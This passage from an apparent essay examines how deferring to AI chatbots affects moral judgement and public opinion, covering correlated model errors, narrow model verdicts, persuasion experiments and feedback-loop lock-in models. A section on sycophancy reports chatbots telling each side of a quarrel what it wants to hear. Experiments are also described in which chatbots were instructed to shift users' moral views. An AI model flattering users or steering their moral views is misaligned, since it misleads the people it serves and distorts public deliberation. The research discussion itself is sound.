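When the copied model is wrong, the wrong side wins by about 580 votes to 420. An observer who assumed everyone had voted independently would take this margin as near-proof that the result was right. Only someone who knew which 300 voters had copied could recover the right answer from the ballots, by counting just the other 701, whose majority would almost certainly be correct.

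One way to discount correlated opinions is to calculate how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose there are n judgements, each with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the judgements were independent, this would be σ² divided by their number. So n correlated judgements are as informative, in this sense, as the following number of independent ones:

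n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 judgements with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 5. Adding another million would make almost no difference, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Yet a correlation of 0.2 might not be obvious from talking to people. If each person is wrong 40% of the time, this correlation means that when one person is wrong, another is wrong 52% of the time.

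The formula measures how precise an average is, and it can overstate how often a majority will be right when many voters rely on one model. Suppose each of the 1,001 voters has a 30% chance of copying the model. The correlation between two voters is then only about 0.04, and the effective number is about 26. A group of 26 independent voters who were each right 69% of the time would have a correct majority about 98% of the time. The real majority is right only 90% of the time, because all the correlation comes from the model, and when the model is wrong, everyone who copied it is wrong too.

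### Does an echo count as evidence?

Alvin Goldman argued that when someone merely echoes a source, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the source's own word. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than his word alone.

Suppose you have no opinion on a question, and Ruth, who is right 80% of the time, answers yes. The odds that the answer is yes are now 4 to 1. If Owen is also right 80% of the time and reaches the same answer independently, the odds become 16 to 1. But if Owen repeats everything Ruth says, he would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so the odds are still 4 to 1. The same is true if he repeats a random selection of her answers. His repeating her raises the odds only if he is more likely to do so when she is right.

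Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He thinks Goldman's examples are unconvincing and his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. He also thinks this matters for how people should treat rumours. It might, because if the people who passed on a rumour would have dropped an implausible one, the fact that it reached you is some evidence for it.

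Jennifer Lackey defends a similar position, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and then criticises. Suppose you are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can still count, depending on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or first satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement is worth something. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If he copied blindly, his answer is worthless, but she puts this down to his irrationality and sees no need for a special rule about dependent opinions.

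Owen would add some evidence if he depended on Ruth autonomously, though less than he would as an independent judge. Suppose he repeats 95% of her correct answers but only 60% of her wrong ones, because some of the wrong ones strike him as odd. His agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by 95/60, raising them from 4 to 1 to a little over 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

Barnett's reply to Lackey gives a case in which nobody is irrational, yet the number of people on each side doesn't matter. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from how the chicken struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone has equally good evidence for their own method. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, you should think the two answers equally likely, because you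 are comparing two equally reliable methods.

Barnett concludes that one opinion depends on another to the extent that you could predict the first from the second. If you could predict it with certainty, it adds nothing. So if you knew Chad would copy Beth whatever she wrote, you learned nothing new from his answer, but if he might have rejected a bad answer, you learned a little.

People who consult the same chatbot may each have sensible grounds for trusting it, but once you know what the chatbot says, you can largely predict what they will say. Their agreement is still worth something, because people do reject some advice, as they did when AdviceAI gave absurd reasons. If a million users accept a chatbot's view of assisted dying, you can infer that the view doesn't look ridiculous to most people, but you could infer nearly as much from a thousand users.

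Coady and Lackey could add that an adviser's popularity is evidence that it is reliable. That is a good argument for trusting a doctor whom patients seek out because her treatments work, but a weaker one for trusting a chatbot's moral advice, because people may have chosen the chatbot for its help with spreadsheets.

### Is a second model an independent check?

Relying on several models would solve much of the problem if their errors were independent. Suppose the 300 copiers split into three groups of 100, and each group follows a different model that is right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right when one model is wrong, and is usually right when two are. All three are wrong only once in a thousand votes. Overall, the majority would be right about 99.7% of the time, compared with 90% when everyone copies the same model. Splitting the copiers would not help if the three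 models always made the same mistakes.

Models' errors are far from independent, at least on factual questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

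Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. This is worrying because someone looking for a second opinion would naturally choose another good model. It also suggests that the problem won't go away as models improve, although the models in the study are now old.

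Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. People who got the same questions wrong would probably also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues do not compare models with people on this measure, but they cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble one another much more than different people's do.

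Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank candidates and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked candidates at random, fewer than 1 candidate in 300 would have got no interviews. With the models, about 1 in 5 got none. Some of this is legitimate, since a weak candidate may deserve rejection everywhere. But if one model misjudges a good candidate, the others may too. The boy with the knife could be in the same position if he applied to other schools and each consulted a different chatbot.

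*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which one. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat, but the shared wrong answers suggest that correlated errors were much of the problem.

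Correlated errors are harder to measure on moral questions, because researchers first have to agree on the right answers. The closest evidence comes from biases that are hard to defend whichever answer is right, such as the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. All but one of the models they tested shared it, so a user who tried several of them could have got the same bad advice repeatedly. Researchers could also check whether different models contradict themselves on the same pairs of reworded questions, which would measure shared mistakes without anyone having to decide the right answer to a dilemma.

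When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so the value of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 99% of the time. That falls to about 93% if the second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. Now suppose someone checks the first model's answer with a sister instead. She is right only 70% of the time, but her errors are independent of the model's. When she and the model agree, they are right about 95% of the time. So agreement from a less reliable person can be stronger evidence than agreement from a more reliable model, provided the person hasn't also consulted a chatbot.

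### When the unaided majority is not so wise

The assisted dying example assumes that voters' errors are independent, which they never are in a real electorate. Voters who never meet still read the same news, use the same concepts and grow up with the same prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes like these correlate people's votes even when nobody influences anybody else, so a secret ballot doesn't remove the correlation.

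Separating the easy questions from the misleading ones makes independence more plausible, but people will probably be wrong more often than not on the misleading ones, even though they may well be right more often than not overall. A newer jury theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for this. In their version, larger groups still do better, but even an enormous group is right only as often as the shared evidence and influences favor the right answer, plus half the time when they favor neither answer.

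The case against copying can be much weaker when voters already share errors. Suppose voters have a common prejudice, like the writers in the earlier example, and are right 65% of the time on four questions in five but only 40% of the time on the fifth. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but without copying the majority is right only 80% of the time. If 30% of voters copy a model that is right 90% of the time, the majority will also be right 90% of the time.

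Once enough people copy the model, the majority is about as reliable as the model. Copying therefore does harm only if the majority would have been more reliable without it. Harm looks certain in the standard example because of the assumption that the unaided majority is almost never wrong.

A majority can also be worse than chance. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent voters will almost always be wrong. If 30% of them copy the model instead, the majority will be right 90% of the time. Most people in some societies once accepted slavery, and a large independent vote there would have confirmed the mistake. An outside adviser with better moral judgment could have done a lot of good.

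A chatbot's moral outlook, however, comes from text and ratings by people much like the voters, so it is not an outside adviser in this sense. Suppose it has fully absorbed their prejudice and is always wrong on the one question in five where that prejudice misleads people. Suppose it also gets 5% of the other questions wrong. It is then right 76% of the time. A voter who is right 60% of the time still gains by copying it, but if 30% of voters do so, the majority's accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. On the questions where prejudice misleads people, the share of voters with the right view also falls, from 40% to 28%, which may make it harder for those voters to win the argument later.

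The harm from many people deferring to a model depends mainly on whether it has the same blind spots as the public. A model free of a common prejudice could be worth deferring to even when many people do it. A model that shares the public's prejudices can still help a confused voter, but it can't correct a mistake that most people make, and each of its own mistakes can change the result of a vote.

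### If there is no right answer

All these calculations assume that one answer about assisted dying is correct. Many people doubt this, and jury theorems do not apply to a question that has no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard a society has constructed for itself would be enough for the theorems, which don't require moral facts that hold for everyone everywhere. The standard only has to be settled before the vote and not depend on the result. On that view, a voter could be right or wrong about what her society's own principles imply.

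People who deny that moral questions have correct answers will usually still accept that parts of the debate over assisted dying are factual. These include whether patients who ask to die often change their minds, whether legalisation puts pressure on disabled people, and whether a proposed safeguard works in practice. If hundreds of voters take a mistaken figure from the same chatbot, they will all make the same factual error.

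A vote can still show what people value, so voters' independence matters for representation. Suppose that 55% of voters would oppose a legalisation measure on their own judgement and 45% would support it. If 30% of each side instead copy a model that supports it, the measure passes with 61.5% of the vote. Nobody has necessarily made a mistake, but the result no longer shows what the voters would have thought for themselves. In effect, the model has determined 30% of the votes, and its developer may have influenced them without meaning to.

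This argument is weaker than the one about truth. People have always taken their values from parents, priests and political parties, and a view can be someone's own even if it came from someone else. A voter who hears a chatbot's case for legalisation, thinks about her father's last months and changes her mind is voting for what she believes. The argument does apply to voters who took the chatbot's verdict on trust and would have taken the opposite verdict just as readily, because their votes are counted but don't reflect anyone's considered view.

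## Does consulting the same systems push public moral opinion toward one view?

If many people copy one chatbot, they can change the result of a vote. Over time they could also make moral opinion less varied. For that to happen, chatbots' answers would have to vary less than people's opinions do, users would have to move towards those answers, and these shifts would have to narrow the range of opinion across the population. There is good evidence that the answers are narrow and some evidence that chatbots can move people, but hardly any about the effect on the range of opinion.

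### How narrow are the models' answers?

On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe something they did, and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, with about 32 verdicts on each. They rewrote the dilemmas in neutral language and put each one to ten models as many times as people had judged it.

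The models mostly agreed with the commenters when the commenters were nearly unanimous. But even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable, when the commenters were split about evenly. In these cases, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Pooling the answers of different models only reduced the gap to about 30 points, so users who consulted different models would have recovered little of the missing variety.

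Thirty people who take a close dilemma to the same model may nearly all get the same verdict, whereas thirty people who ask their friends will probably get a mixture. A single friend asked thirty times would also give much the same verdict each time, but public opinion depends on what different people hear.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all those they mentioned, and autonomy alone made up 22%. The commenters' own ten most common made up only 35%. The gap was smaller within a single dilemma, where the models' reasons averaged 0.46 and people's averaged 0.57 on a measure of variety that runs from 0 to 1 (normalised entropy). Reddit commenters aren't a representative sample of any country, so the exact figures may not apply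 elsewhere.

Other research has found the same exaggeration. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models share people's average preferences on these questions, but where people only lean toward one choice, the models make that choice almost every time.

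A narrow range of AI answers is not necessarily near the middle of public opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday chatbot requests and chose among answers that reflected different values. For example, a chatbot could comfort a grieving person by appealing to their faith or by saying only that healing takes time.

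In every country, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced average. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular answers over traditional ones, and answers that stressed self-expression over those that stressed security. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

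Part of this contrast is probably statistical. Each participant saw only 20 of the 60 requests, while the models answered all of them, so people's averages would be more scattered even if their values were no more varied. But this doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way. A bigger limitation is that the survey is only indirect evidence about moral verdicts. It measured which answers people wanted from a chatbot, mostly to requests for things like travel tips and help with writing.

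The best-known study of similarity between models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is even less relevant. It gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Responses from different models scored between 71% and 82% on average, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 10% and 20%.

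Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. They found that responses with quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 70% to 72%. Some sameness remains after correcting for this, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. People have also likened time to a river for thousands of years, but neither study compared the models' answers with people's.

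### Do users move towards the model?

In the AdviceAI experiments, advice shifted people's answers immediately, but nobody checked whether the change lasted. Two studies from 2026 did check, and in both, the researchers told the chatbot which way to push people.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o: a deontological one, which reasoned from moral rules such as a rule against harming innocent people, and a utilitarian one, which aimed for the best overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

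The researchers scored people's leanings with a method called process dissociation. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so the two theories conflict. In the other half, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. If P₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories conflict, and P₂ is the share they reject when the theories agree, their scores are

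utilitarian score: U = P₂ − P₁

deontological score: D = P₁/(1 − U)

Someone who rejects four of the ten acts in the conflicting cases and nine of the ten in the others has a utilitarian score of 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.8. The method needs two scores because a person can care about both rules and consequences, or about neither.

Each version of the chatbot raised the score it was meant to raise and left the other roughly unchanged. Both shifts were large, about one standard deviation of people's initial scores. Two weeks later, 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained.

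The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who never used the chatbot, and it found similar shifts. Participants also rated eleven proposed policies that the experiment had not asked them to discuss. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, reduced their agreement with ten of the policies. On a seven-point scale, the estimated drop was about half a point for abortion rights and about a fifth of a point for assisted dying. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear effect of this kind. These estimates assume that the change in moral leanings caused the change in policy views, which is plausible but hard to establish from a single session.

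Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting shifts as a sign that people had adopted the principles as their own. They may be right, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, and some participants may have remembered their earlier decisions.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, ran a smaller test of the same idea with 53 young people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for a more lenient rating if the first rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. For the other four, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs.

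Among the 47 people who came back about two weeks later, ratings that had started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had given any low ratings, and those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. In both cases, the further change between the conversation and the follow-up could easily be chance. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that made small talk.

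Very high and very low ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Their comparison can't show what would have happened if people had simply thought about the act for another five minutes, because the other chatbot discussed a different subject.

So a chatbot can move people's moral views for at least two weeks when instructed to. Nobody knows how far an ordinary chatbot moves them without such instructions. The AdviceAI experiments don't answer this either, because the researchers again chose which side the advice would take. Garcia and colleagues found that people may also resist answers they think a machine wrote.

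### Does the spread get narrower?

No study seems to have measured whether using chatbots narrows the spread of moral opinion in a population. Lyu and Teng and their colleagues tested whether averages moved, which can happen without the spread narrowing.

Suppose five people rate their support for assisted dying from 0 to 100, and they all use a chatbot whose answers amount to a rating of 80. The table shows three ways their average could rise from 50 to 56.

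| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
| Everyone rises by 6 points | 16, 36, 56, 76, 96 | 56 | 28.3 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 80 | 24, 40, 56, 72, 88 | 56 | 22.6 |
| Only people at 50 or above change | 10, 30, 60, 85, 95 | 56 | 32.2 |

Opinion converges only if everyone moves part of the way towards the chatbot's position. If the chatbot mainly strengthens the views of people who already lean that way, average opinion shifts by the same amount, but people become more divided.

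Even pure copying can increase disagreement at first. Suppose 30% of people support some policy, the chatbot supports it too, and 30% of people on each side copy the chatbot. Support rises to 51%, and the chance that two people picked at random disagree rises from 42% to 50%. Disagreement falls below its original level only when more than 57% of people copy. If the chatbot had taken the majority's side, disagreement would have fallen from the start. The models that Russo and colleagues tested relied heavily on the values people mention most, which should speed up convergence. But the models in the survey by Zhang and colleagues differed considerably from the average person, so their influence might increase disagreement before reducing it.

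The published figures from the two experiments suggest that both groups' views shifted without converging, although neither team tested for a change in spread. People who talked to the utilitarian chatbot became more utilitarian on average, but the standard deviation of their utilitarian scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95, and to 1.05 two weeks later. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the spread of deontological scores hardly changed.

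The Hong Kong experiment comes closer to showing convergence. When the high and low ratings of the 26 people who gave both are pooled, their standard deviation falls from about 2.3 to about 2.0 by the follow-up. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, this one was instructed to argue high ratings down and low ratings up, so some narrowing would be expected if it persuaded anyone.

### What could pull opinion apart?

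Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the man with the laptop sells it online for $300 and his uncle is hurt. The man tells a chatbot that he badly needed the money, and it replies that his choice was understandable. When the uncle tells the same chatbot that his nephew broke a promise, it replies that he has every right to be upset. By agreeing with each of them, the chatbot has moved their views further apart.

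Some of the findings about personal conflicts fit this pattern. When the Reddit commenters were divided, models usually judged the behaviour acceptable, and the behaviour judged on that forum is normally the asker's own. But "acceptable" was also the commenters' more common verdict overall, so the models may only have been following the majority. Researchers could test this by describing the same quarrel to the model from the other person's side.

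The one-sided verdicts on partners that Claude gave in the study by Sharma and colleagues are more worrying, because users tended to give such conversations good ratings. Developers who train models on these ratings may unintentionally reward one-sided verdicts.

Sycophancy can only reinforce an opinion that the user already has and reveals. Someone who has never considered whether it is wrong to read a dead parent's diary gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with when she asks. She will get its default answer, and so will everyone else who asks in the same way. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore entrench people's disagreements about abortion while leading them towards one view about diaries. Convergence may be most likely on new moral questions, because few people have settled opinions on them.

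Personalisation could preserve more variety. If a chatbot had learned that a grieving user was religious, it could appeal to her faith, and it could give her neighbour a secular answer. Zhang and colleagues show that developers can't take this for granted. They usually teach a model people's preferences by letting them choose among several of its answers. But in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers included none that reflected traditional values, or none that stressed security, so people could not choose one. Simply asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The models could evidently express other values but didn't do so by default.

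A personalised chatbot might keep people's opinions different without helping them understand each other. If it gives a religious user only religious reasons and her neighbour only secular ones, each may become more confident and less able to see why the other disagrees.

Competition between developers also works against convergence if their models have different values. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is a small example. Two groups started with almost the same average utilitarian score, and each talked to its own version of a chatbot, with the two versions holding opposite principles. The conversations made the sample as a whole more divided. The standard deviation across all 124 people rose from about 0.8 to about 1.1, and it was still about 1.1 two weeks later.

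Commercial models differ much less than those two versions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested them using moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgements by a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each company's models weighted these concerns differently, but most gave more weight than a sample of American adults did to the concerns liberals stress, and less to those conservatives stress. This result is tentative because the human baseline was a single survey. If it is right, a user who switches companies will get a somewhat different view from the same side of the political spectrum.

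The effect on public opinion also depends on how people choose their chatbots. If they use whichever one came with their phone, differences between the companies' models will add a little random variety. If conservatives and liberals each choose a chatbot that shares their values, opinion could split along existing lines, which would be a bigger change but would require models to differ more than they do now.

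### Would convergence be a bad thing?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of dissent, John Stuart Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one leaves out. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the true opinion as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it. So Mill thought a whole society could lose moral understanding in roughly the way Hills thinks a person does by deferring.

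Mill was mainly arguing against silencing people, which chatbots don't do, but opinions also lose their defenders if everyone drifts towards a different one. A chatbot will argue for any side on request, but Mill would probably not have accepted it as a replacement, because he wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest. The results from Lyu and colleagues cast some doubt on this requirement, since GPT-4o moved people towards either of two opposed theories and can't have believed both. Still, users have to think of asking a chatbot for the other side, while a human opponent will raise it without being asked.

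Wark (2024) argues in *Echo Chambers and Moral Progress* that effective moral reasoning needs people who disagree and who respect each other enough to take the disagreement seriously. Moral progress often requires people to correct bad moral judgements, and Wark thinks reasoning is usually the best way to do this deliberately. But people reason badly by themselves. They look for arguments that support what they already believe, and powerful people are especially good at overlooking the interests of others. Someone who agrees with them will probably share these biases and let a weak argument pass.

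If Wark is right, the spread of opinion is a poor measure of what matters. Suppose half the population opposes assisted dying and half supports it, and everyone discusses it only with a chatbot that agrees with them. Opinion is as varied as it can be on a yes-or-no question, but nobody has to answer an objection. A society with less disagreement might reason better if the people who disagreed talked to each other. Sycophancy could prevent convergence and still cause the harm Wark fears.

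Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that people who defer on moral questions fail to do their share. On her view, Western societies treat moral truth as something to discover with everybody's help, and every competent adult has a duty to exercise their own moral judgement, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. Even a vague feeling that a conclusion must be wrong is useful, because it may signal a mistake. Fileva explains the asymmetry between moral and factual testimony by pointing out that most people's opinions about physics, for example, would add nothing.

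Fileva gives the example of reviewing a journal manuscript when the other reviewer is better qualified. Adopting the other reviewer's verdict would be inappropriate, even if that verdict is more likely to be right. The obvious reason is that the editor wanted two opinions and would get only one. Someone who passes on a chatbot's view of assisted dying likewise adds little to the discussion. Fileva also says that dissent is good evidence of a problem partly because dissenters usually face bad consequences for speaking up. People who repeat what a popular chatbot says face no such consequences.

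Fileva thinks deference can be justified when the stakes are high and somebody else is more likely to be right, so she could agree with Enoch about the most serious decisions. The duty she proposes also seems compatible with consulting a chatbot, provided that people think for themselves first and say so when they disagree with it. Her weakest claim is that a society is more likely to find the moral truth if it consults everyone. As with the votes on assisted dying, that depends on whether people share prejudices. She could reply that shared prejudices are a reason to listen more carefully to the few who don't have them.

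None of this shows that agreement is bad in itself. Almost everyone now rejects slavery, and that agreement is one of the clearest moral gains in history. Wark uses Britain's abolition of slavery as an example of progress. His argument requires conflict on the way to a better view, but not after people have reached it. Mill went further and thought that human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths that people no longer dispute, though he regretted that people would lose the exercise of defending them and hoped that teachers would find a substitute.

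It might not matter much if some people reject slavery only because others told them to. They may not understand what is wrong with it as well as they should, but society would be far worse if they accepted it. But people who had merely deferred to a chatbot might abandon their view if it began to defend slavery, while people who understand why slavery is wrong would keep theirs.

But chatbots would produce little new agreement about slavery, because nearly everyone agrees about it already. They could have much more effect on questions that still divide people, and on those questions the models in the Reddit study tended to choose one side. In the early eighteenth century, people were at best divided about slavery. A model trained on British writing of the time would have learned far more from people who profited from slavery or took it for granted than from the few who condemned it, and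 hardly anything from enslaved people. If the public had converged on that model's view, abolition would probably have taken longer.

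## What happens when opinions taken from AI systems return to their training data?

A woman who takes a chatbot's word that assisted dying should be legal may later argue for it online, or give a thumbs-up to another reply that supports it. Developers train new models partly on what people write and how they rate answers. The chain of deference then becomes a loop, because the opinion she took from one model can help shape the next.

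Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could end in lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. The mathematical model is the most useful because it gives an exact condition under which the loop leads to lock-in.

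### Counting the same evidence twice

The model describes a group trying to estimate an unknown quantity. This might be the share of patients asking for an assisted death who later change their minds, a factual question that matters to the moral one. In each round, every member makes a new observation, such as reading a report from one hospital. The observations are right on average, but each contains random error.

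Each member has a private estimate, μ̂, which is the average of their own observations. Their confidence in it, p, grows in proportion to the number of observations. They also have an aggregate belief, ν̂, which combines the private estimate with what other members tell them. Other people only ever hear the aggregate belief. If a member hears from others whose confidence is q₁, q₂ and so on, and trusts them to the degrees w₁, w₂ and so on, her new confidence is

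q = p + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Her new aggregate belief is an average of her private estimate and the beliefs she has heard, weighted by the same amounts. A trust of 0 means she ignores someone, and a trust of 1 means she takes their confidence at face value.

This is the right way to combine independent sources, but in a loop the sources aren't independent. Suppose Maya has made ten observations, a chatbot has made none, and they trust each other completely. She tells the chatbot what she thinks, and it now has ten observations' worth of confidence. When it repeats her view to her, she adds its ten to her own and has twenty. She reports back, hears the view again, and has thirty, although there are still only ten observations.

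The chatbot's developers make the same mistake when they treat Maya's ratings as independent evidence about which answers are good, because the chatbot's earlier answers helped form the opinions behind those ratings.

### The threshold for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues record who trusts whom in a trust matrix. For one chatbot and three users, it looks like this:

| | Trust in the chatbot | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 | Trust in user 3 |
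|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is the chatbot's trust in each user, meaning how strongly it learns from their preferences, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the chatbot. If the group has N members, including the chatbot, their aggregate beliefs fail to converge on the truth when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

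Otherwise they do converge on it. Both results hold with probability 1.

Suppose there are 100 users, so that N is 101, and both kinds of trust are 0.11. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the chatbot discounts each unit to 0.11 and adds up the discounted units to get 11. Each user then discounts the chatbot's 11 units to 1.21. So on every round trip, the users' old confidence comes back 21% larger, with no new evidence.

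If both kinds of trust are 0.9 instead, each unit comes back as 0.81, then about 0.66, and the echoes fade. One unit and all its echoes add up to about 5.3 units. The users will be overconfident, but new evidence can still change their opinions.

Above the threshold, the echoes outweigh the evidence. With trust at 0.11, the equations imply that after 50 rounds the chatbot will be as confident as if it had 68,000 observations, although the whole group has made only 5,050. Maya's own 50 observations will then make up less than 1% of her aggregate belief, so she will defer to the chatbot almost completely, even though she discounted its confidence by almost 90%.

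In the theorem as printed, the private estimate μ̂ fails to reach the truth. This is a slip, because μ̂ is an average of a person's own observations and approaches the truth whatever anyone else says. The proof uses the aggregate belief ν̂, and the result holds for that.

### How wrong would the group be?

The theorem shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right answer. In the example with 100 users, the group's final error would typically be about 3% of the error in a single observation, which hardly matters. The error is this small because the users' first few rounds of observations already form a large, unbiased sample before the group's belief locks in.

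The loop is much more harmful when the early evidence is misleading. It gives the most weight to the oldest observations because they have passed through it the most times. Everything the group learns after round 50 gets less than 1% of the weight in its final belief. Suppose early news coverage concentrates on one unusual clinic, so the observations in the first 50 rounds are ten percentage points too low, and later ones are accurate on average. If everyone counted each observation once, the error would shrink to half a point by round 1,000, but in the loop it would stay at almost ten points forever.

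Moral mistakes may often follow this pattern. For example, if a feedback loop between people and AI systems had already settled on the views in early British writing about slavery, the testimony of enslaved people that reached the public later would have had almost no influence.

### Do real users fit the model?

The zeros in the trust matrix mean that users never talk to each other. In this model, conversation between users would make lock-in more likely, because they would count each other's repeated opinions too. If both kinds of trust are 0.08, a group of 100 users stays below the threshold. If each user also trusts each of five friends to the degree 0.1, the group rises above the threshold.

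Under the model, even a village without a chatbot could lock in. If each villager gave ten neighbours a trust of 0.11 each, their confidence would grow by about 10% a round. People have presumably trusted their neighbours at least that much for most of history, and moral opinion has still changed, sometimes completely. So the model must leave out something that breaks such loops. Real conversations contain reasons and objections as well as verdicts, and people may realise they have heard the same opinion from the same source before.

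The model assumes that users treat the chatbot as an independent source, however often it repeats their own views, and never wonder why its confidence keeps rising. This assumption has some basis, since a user can't see how a chatbot reached its view of assisted dying and has little chance of noticing that part of the view came from people who had asked a chatbot. Even a crude correction would help, such as never treating the chatbot as more than a hundred times as confident as oneself.

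Trust may also shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. This greatly affects the result. If the chatbot adds up a million users' opinions, trust of just over 0.001 on each side is enough for lock-in. If it averages them, each user's weight is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so users would have to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Real models probably do something in between. They often turn a slight lean in public opinion into a near-certain answer, so they don't simply average, but nobody has measured λ₁ for a real model.

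The model is too optimistic in one way, because it assumes that users never stop gathering evidence, and people who defer may stop. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) assesses a second model, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. An AI system that gives them the answer saves them the work but adds nothing to that knowledge, which can shrink until everyone is worse off. The paper criticises the second model for depending on how readily people give up the effort, which nobody has measured, and for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. If the second model applies to morals, someone who asks a chatbot about every promise will form fewer judgements of their own, and later AI systems will have fewer first-hand judgements to learn from.

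### A hundred simulated users

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions taken from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The topics included whether a falling population would be good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The authority read the group's opinions and offered a view, and everyone then updated their opinions.

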